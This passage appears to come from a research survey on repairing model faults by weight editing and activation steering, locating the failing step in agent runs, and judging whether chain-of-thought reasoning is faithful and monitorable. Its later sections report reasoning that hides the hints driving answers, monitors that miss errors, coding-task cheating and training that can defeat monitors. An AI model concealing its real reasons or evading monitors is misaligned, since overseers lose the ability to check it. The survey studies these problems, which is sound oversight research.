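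The edit changes the value for any other key $k$ in proportion to its overlap with $k^*$. For example, suppose keys have two numbers, $C$ is the identity matrix, which has no effect, and $k^*$ is $(1, 0)$. The value for the key $(0, 1)$ does not change, while the value for $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves by 60% of the gap. The correction therefore carries over to variants of the faulty input, which have similar keys, but it also damages unrelated inputs whose keys happen to be similar.

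*Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) applies the method to an English–German translator that wrote "10 Meter" for "10 yards" in one sentence but translated "yards" correctly in another. The edit makes a layer treat "yards" in the faulty sentence as it does in the correct one, so a single good example is enough. Raunak and Menezes tried the edit in each encoder layer, and it had an effect in only a few.

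They also repaired a hallucination, a memorised translation that left out part of the source, and a tendency, learned from bad training data, to drop "(DE)" from the start of a sentence. The hallucination edit had one test input and the other two edits had ten each. The unedited system failed on all of these inputs and had a BLEU score of 32.9.

| Fault | Test inputs corrected | BLEU after the edit | BLEU without edit-dropout |
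|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 100% | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Memorised translation | 80% | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| Dropped "(DE)" | 100% | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| Wrong unit | 20% | 32.6 | 31.2 |

Edit-dropout sets randomly chosen parts of the added matrix to zero. Without it, two of the edits ruined the translator. Even with it, restoring a dropped "(DE)" lowered BLEU by 3.1, too large a loss for such a small fault. The edit that did the least damage corrected the unit in only 2 of 10 sentences. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples had almost eliminated the same type of error without visible harm. Raunak and Menezes suspect that an edit to the decoder would suit unit errors better, because the encoder represents the faulty and correct sentences so similarly.

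### Editing facts in language models

Researchers have mostly used rank-one edits, through a method called ROME, to change facts language models have learned. An edit might make a model complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany" instead of "South Africa".

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used this example to examine how such an edit works, by converting the model's internal numbers into likely next words at every layer. In the unedited model, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. If the edit had updated the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one. Evidence from one fact is weak, but it suggests the edit created a shortcut to the new answer.

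Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for damage beyond the edited facts. They made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and had the original and edited models write free-form answers to thousands of unrelated prompts. One language model proposed descriptions of how the answers differed. A second one used each description to guess which model had written other answers, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that helped it do better than chance.

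The edited model often drifted to politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, for example by describing entertainers as political figures. Some of the edits concerned similar facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania, so their content had apparently spread to other answers. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. However, its answers to a standard set of yes-or-no questions about its attitudes had hardly changed, so a team that measured locality only with those questions would have found almost no side effects.

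The differences were subtle in individual answers, and the guesses averaged between 0.63 and 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROME is an old method with a reputation for disruptive edits, so newer methods may do better. Still, ten edits were enough to change how the model wrote about unrelated subjects.

### Thousands of edits in a row

A model in use would need many corrections over time, and each one changes weights that earlier ones have already changed. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies two dangers in this, that the model can forget earlier edits and that the accumulated changes can make it drift until its general abilities collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to repeated updates that distort the strongest patterns in the weight matrices, on which general abilities depend.

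Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that two standard editors failed after about 2,000 successive edits, while making 10,000 edits in one calculation still worked well. If an editor computes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, the changes accumulate where their keys overlap. They proved that the size of the weights can then grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the editor takes earlier keys into account, the growth is at most logarithmic.

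Their method gives the same result after every edit as if someone had made all the edits so far at once. It keeps the original weights $W_0$ and two running sums, and after edit $j$ it sets

$$W_j = W_0 + B_jA_j^{-1},\quad A_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}k_ik_i^\top+\lambda_2K_0K_0^\top,\quad B_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}r_ik_i^\top.$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap between the target value for edit $i$ and the value the original weights give, and $K_0$ holds keys for existing knowledge that the edits should not change. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance new facts against old ones. Because each calculation starts from the original weights, the total change has a fixed upper limit regardless of the number of edits.

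The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two standard collections of facts.

| | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts, original wording | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Edited facts, paraphrased | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
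| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The method clearly prevents collapse. Its weak point is generality on CounterFact, where about half of the edits failed when the question was reworded. This was true from the beginning, so the long series of edits is not the cause. Scores on unrelated prompts were low, but the table starts at 1,000 edits and doesn't include the unedited model's score, so it doesn't show how much of this the edits caused. On a version of Llama 3, the CounterFact score on these prompts was 21.0% after 300 edits and 21.5% after 6,000, which suggests that any damage did not build up.

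Results for other editors depend on whether edits are made in groups or one at a time. *More Edits, More Stable* reports that two editors, one of them RLEdit, kept working through 20,000 edits made in groups of 100 because a step normalised each update. Without that step, they collapsed immediately. When Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time, RLEdit's success rate on Llama 3 fell to zero by 6,000 edits. Ordinary fine-tuning on one fact at a time had already failed completely after 300 edits.

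### Stopping one harmful answer

Other repairs change a model's internal activations while it runs and leave its weights alone, as two of the remedies for Whisper's hallucinations did. Developers might use this to stop a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer it should refuse. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how local such repairs are. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a harmful, usable answer, and checked each by hand.

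For each harmful prompt, another language model wrote 19 variants with the same intent, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the form of the original question but asked for something innocent, and five used its alarming words in an innocent way. A good repair should make the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones.

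The researchers tested four methods that strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. The table shows the results for two of the models. The MMLU columns give the change in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen 3B: harmful refused | Qwen 3B: harmless answered | Qwen 3B: MMLU | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless answered | Llama 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1% | 98.6% | | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
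| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.9 | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 84.4% | −2.5 | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 |
| AST | 95.6% | 66.8% | −20.8 | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 |
| CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | −3.4 | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 |

CAST on Llama shows why it matters which unrelated inputs a developer tests. The model's MMLU score barely changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have called the repair harmless. But the model now refused more than a quarter of the innocent questions close to the harmful one. Some methods reacted more to the form of a question than to its words. AlphaSteer on Llama, for example, mostly refused innocent questions that had the same structure as the harmful one.

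These figures come from an automatic refusal classifier, which matched human judgments on 92.6% of a sample of 202 answers. It missed refusals slightly more often than it wrongly flagged other answers as refusals, so the true share of harmless prompts answered is probably a little lower than reported. The models in the table are small, and a method that strengthens refusal in general is an imprecise way to correct one failure.

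AlphaSteer, the most local of these repairs on Qwen, made the model refuse about one in 23 of the harmless neighbours it had answered before and lowered its MMLU score by 4.9 points. Ordinary users seldom ask questions so close to a harmful one, so the refusals would be rarer in practice, but the loss on MMLU would affect everyone. Fine-tuning on one type of translation error has the best record among the repairs that change a network's behaviour, though BLEU scores are the only evidence that it is local. None of these repairs gives engineers the assurance they had after deleting a row from a phrase table.

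## Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

All of these repairs begin with a known fault, so when an agent fails at a long task, someone first has to find where it went wrong. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an ordinary program throws an error at the point of failure, while an agent can carry on and deliver a wrong result with no sign of trouble.

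The developer has the trajectory, and each step may include the model's written reasoning as well as an action and its result. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.

Nobody designed the steps of an agent's run as checkpoints, although they look like the stages of a pipeline. In the captioning pipeline, the word detector did the same job for every photograph, so crowdworkers could say what a correct word list would contain. An agent's step is whatever the model did between one tool result and the next. Step 14 may be a file search in one run and an edit in another, and often has no single correct version.

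### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. For a failed run, the decisive error is at step

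$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

The steps before $t$ stay as they were, and the later ones adapt to the correction.

In a hypothetical run, someone asks an agent to pay a supplier's June invoice minus any credit notes, which record money the supplier owes back. The correct payment is €1,000.

1. The agent opens the May invoice by mistake.
2. It notices the date and opens the June invoice, which is for €1,200.
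3. It looks for credit notes in last year's folder and finds none. This year's folder contains one for €200.
4. It writes that the amount due is €1,200.
5. The payment tool returns an error because the account number contains a space.
6. The agent removes the space and pays €1,200.

Step 3 is the decisive error, because the agent would probably have paid €1,000 if it had searched the right folder then. Step 5 is the only step with an error message, but that error is unrelated to the wrong amount. The damage occurs at step 6, but steps 4 and 6 were both reasonable given what the agent had found.

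The definition is less clear about step 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after a correction are also correct. Taken literally, this assumption makes step 1 decisive, because a perfect agent that opened the right invoice would go on to pay the right amount. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) avoids this problem by assigning no blame to a mistake that the system later corrects.

### Testing a suspected step

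The definition describes a correct-and-rerun experiment like the one on the captioning pipeline. This is harder to do on an agent, partly because two runs from the same starting point can differ. Suppose the invented agent, rerun from step 3 without correction, would search the right folder four times in ten. One successful rerun after a correction would then be weak evidence that the correction helped. A fair test would compare the success rates of many reruns with the correction and many without it.

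Rerunning an agent from an earlier step also requires restoring its environment to that point, and a real payment can't be undone. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that most settings don't allow the environment to be restarted at an arbitrary step. People who label failed runs usually can't do the rerun, so they read the run and judge what would have happened.

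A run can also fail because of mistakes at several steps. Suppose the supplier had emailed a second credit note, for €50, and the agent had missed it in a separate search. Correcting one search would still lead to the wrong payment if the agent made the other mistake, so no single correction would fix the run. Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the later steps are correct puts all the blame on the earliest mistake and so hides this problem. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by looking for the smallest set of steps whose joint correction would give the right result. Yeh and colleagues count every erroneous step that contributed to the failure and that the agent did not later correct, whether or not correcting it would fix the run.

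### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a benchmark called Who&When. All come from multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with named roles take turns. Most of the runs come from teams that a program assembled, one for each question, and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with separate agents for jobs such as browsing the web and reading files, and have up to 130 steps.

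Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. This took them about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then tested three ways of having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, find the same agent and step. The model read the whole run at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining steps contained the mistake. The table gives the results when the model did not have the correct answer to the original question.

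| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole run at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

GPT-4o could often name the agent at fault, but finding the step was harder. On the generated teams, all three methods picked the right step less often than random guessing would when the model didn't have the correct answer to the task. Giving it the answer helped on those teams, and reading one step at a time found 25.5% of the decisive steps. On the longest runs by hand-built teams, step accuracy was close to zero.

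The diagnoses were more useful when totaled. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors in Magentic-One. A developer deciding which agent to improve can use these totals even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

### Better models and better-organised logs

Newer models do much better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 50.8% of the runs by generated teams and 35.7% of the runs by hand-built teams, or only 10 of 28. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the whole benchmark and reported 46.4% and 22.4% when it read each run all at once. With so few long runs, a gap of several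 points between two methods may mean very little.

FALAT, the system that Rafi and colleagues built, tries to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on:

1. From the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, a language model writes down how the task should have gone. It does not see the steps yet, so the failed run's own reasoning cannot mislead it.
2. It summarises the run in short sections and lists suspicious steps.
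3. It labels how those steps relate, for example whether one builds on another or corrects it, and drops any whose effects never reach the final answer.
4. For the three strongest candidates, it judges whether a correction would have led to the right answer. It then compares the winner with the neighbouring steps.

The last stage imitates the rerun without carrying it out, so the result still depends on a model's guess about what would have happened.

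FALAT found the exact step in 29.1% of the hand-built runs. Rafi and colleagues ran CHIEF, the earlier system from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, and its best score was 17.0%. But the CHIEF paper reports 29.3% on the same runs, and 45.6% on the generated teams, where FALAT scored 46.0%. Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF's published code with Opus 5 and got only 19.0% on the hand-built runs. The disagreement may come from different models and settings, but it leaves little firm evidence that FALAT improved on CHIEF.

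Bakish and colleagues improved the way the log is presented by turning each run into a graph whose links show which step reused which earlier output. A model starts from a suspicious point and moves the blame back along a link only if it can confirm from the log that the earlier output contained the error. With Opus 5, the system found 55.2% of the decisive steps in the generated teams' runs.

A much simpler change, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the text, also raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on these runs from 20.6% to 48.4%. On the hand-built runs, the full graph method scored 29.3% (17 of 58), the same as the CHIEF paper's figure.

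The step at fault can come in the middle of a chain, so tracing the blame back as far as possible would be a mistake. *DeFA* (2026) describes a run from the Who&When dataset in which one agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count was given at step 19. The annotators blamed the comparison at step 16.

FAMAS reruns the whole task several times and looks for actions that are more common in failures. In the CHIEF paper's comparison, it had the highest step score on the hand-built runs, 41.4%, but scored only 23.8% on the generated teams. It had the correct answers and used about eight times as much text per run as CHIEF. Rerunning seems to help mainly on long runs, where reading the log is least reliable.

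### Methods that need little or no labelling

Marking decisive steps by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to avoid it. Yeh and colleagues trained a small network called OAT on only 100 successful runs. It learns how a language model's internal numbers usually change from step to step, then flags the steps of a failed run that depart from this pattern. OAT is at least 200 times as fast as prompting a language model.

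An unusual step is not necessarily the decisive one. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe how a plausible but wrong tool request can lead to a string of error messages and failed retries, which look far more suspicious than the request itself. Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. It gives each step $i$ a first score $S_i$ for how poorly it fits the patterns of ordinary steps, then adds some of the suspicion from later steps that depend on it:

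$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ measures how much attention a language model pays to step $i$ when it processes step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how much suspicion passes back to earlier steps. Suppose a wrong search scores 3 and a failed retry that depends on it scores 4. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the search rises to $3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$, while the retry stays at 4 because no step follows it.

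With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the generated teams' runs and 34.5% of the hand-built teams' runs. The best competing method on the same model scored 39.7% and 21.8%, and OAT scored 16.7% and 10.1%. SOAP still relies on some labels, because the researchers chose its settings using annotated runs, a fifth of each collection. Only about 29 of the test runs came from hand-built teams.

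Zheng and colleagues found that models' internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to score each step from a model's activations. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe identified 47.6% of the decisive steps in the generated teams' runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of asking the model. The probe learns from labelled steps, so it may partly reflect habits in the labelling.

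### Scores that need no reading

A method can score well on some benchmarks without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared attribution methods with rules such as always naming the last step. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers and a program judges success from the final state of a database.

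The program can replay the agent's changes on a fresh copy of the database to find the one that made the goal unreachable. That change may not be the decisive error as Zhang and colleagues define it. In the invented run, the goal becomes unreachable at step 6, the payment, but the decisive error is step 3.

Only 66 of 596 failures by a small Llama model, or 11.1%, contained such a step. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible, and the benchmark marks that as the step where the run went wrong. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs, better than any method that read the run. When the researchers kept only the failures with a step that replay had confirmed, always naming the last step did about as well as chance.

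The failures outside the 11.1% may also have had a decisive error in the earlier sense. An agent may give up because of a mistake it made ten steps before, and correcting that mistake might have saved the run.

This trick works much less well on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right for 15.9% of the generated teams' runs, and always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-built teams' runs. The best methods of 2026 score about three to three and a half times as high, so they do use the content of the runs. But in Zhang and colleagues' table, the best score on the hand-built teams' runs is 8.8%, which is lower than the last-step rule's 12%.

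Researchers can label the faulty step more reliably if they cause the failure themselves, because they know where they put the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent makes by itself.

### Runs by a single agent

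The systems in Who&When resemble pipelines because their agents have named roles. Identifying the agent at fault is much like identifying the stage at fault in a pipeline, and models do this better than they identify the step where the run went wrong. A single trained agent has no separate roles, so only the harder task of finding the step remains.

The most careful evidence comes from coding agents, which fix bugs or add features in large software projects. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) labelled 102 failed runs that averaged 51.7 steps. Before any discussion, two annotators agreed on the decisive step with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

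The annotators also carried out the experiment in the definition on 30 randomly chosen runs. They rewrote the marked step without looking at the known solution, then let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded, which is good evidence that correcting the marked step is enough. Reruns from the same point without the correction would make this evidence stronger. The experiment does not show that correcting an earlier step would have failed.

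The 102 runs are easier to diagnose than most. The researchers started with 364 suitable failures and kept only those with exactly one failing test, because multiple failing tests may come from separate mistakes. This removed most of the cases in which steps might fail together.

About three-quarters of the text in these runs is tool output, such as long listings of code. TrajAudit, the researchers' diagnostic system, hides any output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error". It uses the failing test to predict which phase of the work went wrong, then has a language model investigate and open the hidden text as needed. It found the exact step in 52.0% of the runs and came within three steps in 65.7%. The best of five other methods found the exact step in 30.4%. Without the prediction from the failing test, TrajAudit's accuracy fell to 34.3%. Agents used in companies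 often have no such test, so diagnosis there is likely to be less accurate.

Longer runs by newer models are harder to label as well as to diagnose. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) collected 86 failed coding runs that averaged 119.7 steps. Annotators received suggestions from three language models and judged each run by reading it, without rerunning anything. The suggestions probably saved a lot of time, but they may also have biased the labels towards the answers that models tend to give.

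Developers can also sort the steps of a coding run into stages after the run ends. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) had a language model judge whether each failed run first went wrong in finding the right file, finding the right lines, writing the change or checking it. A model with 30 billion parameters failed mostly at finding the file. Two larger ones usually found the right lines but then wrote a faulty change. When the researchers left one of the larger models with only a command line, the share of its failures that began with the wrong file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. A developer could respond by restoring the search tools, without knowing the exact step where any single run went wrong.

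*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that failed coding runs are usually longer than successful ones, but their lengths overlap too much to explain why a particular run failed.

Finding the step where a run went wrong may not show what needs fixing. In the invented run, the agent might have searched last year's folder because its instructions named that folder, or because the search tool opened it by default. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose developers replay a failed conversation, where they can, changing the model, the instructions or the tools one at a time. If the replays don't isolate the cause, they label the failure "multi-cause or unknown" rather than assign it to the model. If a tool's failure were assigned to the model, training could teach the model to work around the broken tool.

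## Reading a trained agent's reasoning and internal states

Many language models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It looks like a replacement for the transcript in a speech-translation pipeline, because it comes between the request and the result and anyone can read it.

But a readable stage helps an engineer find faults only if the later steps depend on it. The translator in a simple speech pipeline receives only the transcript, whereas a language model writing its answer has access to both its reasoning and the original prompt. Something in the prompt can therefore change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

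### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace can be faithful without being monitorable, and vice versa. It is faithful if the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the behaviour, and monitorable if a reader can detect a given behaviour from it.

Suppose an agent that checks expense claims approves a director's claim for a dinner that cost more than the limit. In its reasoning trace, it writes that the dinner is over the limit but that the client was important. In fact it approves any claim from a director, so it would have approved this one whoever the client was. Someone reading the trace for approvals over the limit would find this one at once, so the behaviour is monitorable, but the trace is unfaithful because the stated reason did not affect the decision.

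Suppose another agent inspects software for security holes and accurately records the reasoning behind its verdict, including a subtle technical mistake. The trace is faithful, but a reader who misses the mistake cannot tell that the verdict is wrong.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often use evidence for faithfulness to support claims about monitorability, or the reverse. In one experiment they gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, 398 multiple-choice questions, each asked once plainly and once with a statement that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. With the statement, the model chose that option on 112 questions.

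A second language model received the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the expert's endorsement had changed the answer. It was right in all 22 cases of a balanced test, but so was a rule that used only the final answer, because every changed answer was the endorsed option. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning revealed the endorsement's influence. Although 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, the researchers could not confirm that the mentions matched the way the endorsement affected the model.

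### The argument for relying on traces

An auditor who treats the reasoning as an intermediate stage relies on five premises:

1. The reasoning mentions whatever decided the answer.
2. The answer depends on the reasoning.
3. The written steps are a sound route to the answer.
4. A reader can recognise the behaviour in question from the reasoning.
5. All this stays true on unfamiliar tasks and after more training.

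If all these conditions hold, the auditor can find the faulty step, correct it and expect the behaviour to change. Detecting bad behaviour requires less, because a monitor that looks for approvals over the limit only needs the reasoning to contain some sign of them, even if the stated reasons are wrong.

### What the reasoning leaves out

The standard way to test whether a model's reasoning mentions what decided its answer is to plant a hint in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to that option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

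The rate varies a great deal between models. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ran a similar test on difficult science questions and had four language models judge the traces. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Even at the best of these rates, the trace did not acknowledge the hint in about one in ten of those cases. These figures can't be compared with those from the earlier study, which used different hints and judges.

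These tests also cover only hints that the researchers planted. In ordinary use, nobody knows beforehand which details of a prompt might matter, so an auditor has no list to check the trace against.

### How far the answer depends on the reasoning

Jia and colleagues describe the problem as one of information flow. Information can reach the answer $A$ from the prompt $P$ through the reasoning $C$, or it can go straight from the prompt. They set three requirements for a faithful trace:

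- The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little doubt about the answer, so that the uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A simple speech pipeline is complete by construction, but a language model has to learn to be complete, and researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure whether it is. Jia and colleagues tried several measures on the two models from their hint test. Measures of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected. A measure of necessity, which hides the reasoning from the model while it answers, ranked them in the wrong order. Comparing two models is also a weak test of any measure.

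Another way to find out how much the reasoning matters is to train models without it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using iGSM, a set of program-generated school mathematics problems. The program records every quantity in a problem and the quantities it depends on, so it can check each written step.

One problem is to find how many organs there are in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), and the marsh has 21 manatees, 3 more than the number of ilea in each. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

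Each small network was trained from scratch to imitate a different kind of reasoning on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows the share of correct answers on new problems. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

| Reasoning in the training examples | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First tenth of the sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
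| Steps copied from a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The third network always wrote steps that belonged to another problem, yet it solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. On easy problems, the network can work out the answer internally, and the written steps don't contribute to it. On hard problems, networks with no relevant reasoning did little better than always answering zero, so the written steps must contribute to the answer there.

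Traces are therefore more trustworthy on tasks that the model cannot do without them. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding. But useful reasoning need not be readable. The network trained on scrambled traces began each solution with a jumble of symbols, and answered as well as the one trained on valid steps.

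### Correct answers with invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues then examined the network trained only on valid steps. A trace passed their check if it was well formed, defined every quantity before using it, had correct arithmetic and used the right inputs at each step.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no error in form or arithmetic |
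|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The second and third columns show that on problems longer than those in its training, the network becomes less accurate and a correct answer becomes much weaker evidence of a sound derivation. The last column counts errors that a reader could not find from the trace alone. In the salt marsh problem, for example, a trace might add the number of manatees to the number of ilea when it should add the number of salivary glands. There are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, so the sum is right, and only a reader who compares the step with the problem would notice the error.

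An invalid trace can still be faithful. If the network used the wrong quantity and wrote that down, the trace accurately records bad reasoning. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, since only 23 answers are possible. The networks had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the researchers warn against drawing direct conclusions about leading models. But the networks had no incentive to conceal anything and their training examples were perfect, so a trace that is reliable on familiar tasks may become unreliable on harder ones even without those problems.

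Some signs of good reasoning can also come from habit. Networks trained on valid steps usually calculate only the quantities the question needs, which earlier researchers took as evidence of planning. But every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same text, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question.

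### Whether a monitor can tell

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures monitors directly with three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must find evidence in the reasoning that the change had an effect. In the second, the model has solved a problem and the monitor looks for evidence of a valid solution. The third uses behaviour that the researchers can label independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. Monitors do much better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the actions, and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

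Scores from the tests that change the input are hard to interpret, because a model given a hint might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much such a test can establish. Let $p_1$ be the rate of the hinted answer with the hint, $p_0$ the rate without it, and $T$ the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. With $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, the share $r$ of answers *caused* by the hint that the monitor flags must satisfy

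$$\max\left\{0, \frac{T+R-1}{R}\right\} \le r \le \min\left\{1, \frac{T}{R}\right\}.$$

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, so $R$ is 0.6, and the monitor flags 70% of the hinted answers. The monitor might then catch anywhere from half to all of the answers that the hint caused. The score that Guan and colleagues had used is the upper limit, here 100%. They published equivalent limits themselves in October 2026.

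Whether a score is based on the upper or lower limit can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how such additions influence them, and scores based on either limit generally rose. But in one test of a small Qwen model, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22.

Monitors can also fail because the subject is too hard for them. In their other experiment, Li and colleagues had three reasoning models look for security holes in code. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

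The jury usually erred by being too lenient, and it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one analysis that the jury unanimously accepted, DeepSeek-14B claimed that a null character inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim is false because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two people who worked from the same material agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.56, while the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15.

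The researchers also had some evidence that the reasoning reflected the model's internal processing. When they removed a pattern in the internal numbers associated with identifying a vulnerability, DeepSeek-14B's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This modest evidence suggests that the jury failed because of its limited skill rather than misleading traces, so making the traces longer or more explicit would probably not help. The strongest juror was GPT-5.4, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better monitors.

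Even a good result may not last, because training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative.

### What METR could establish from the records

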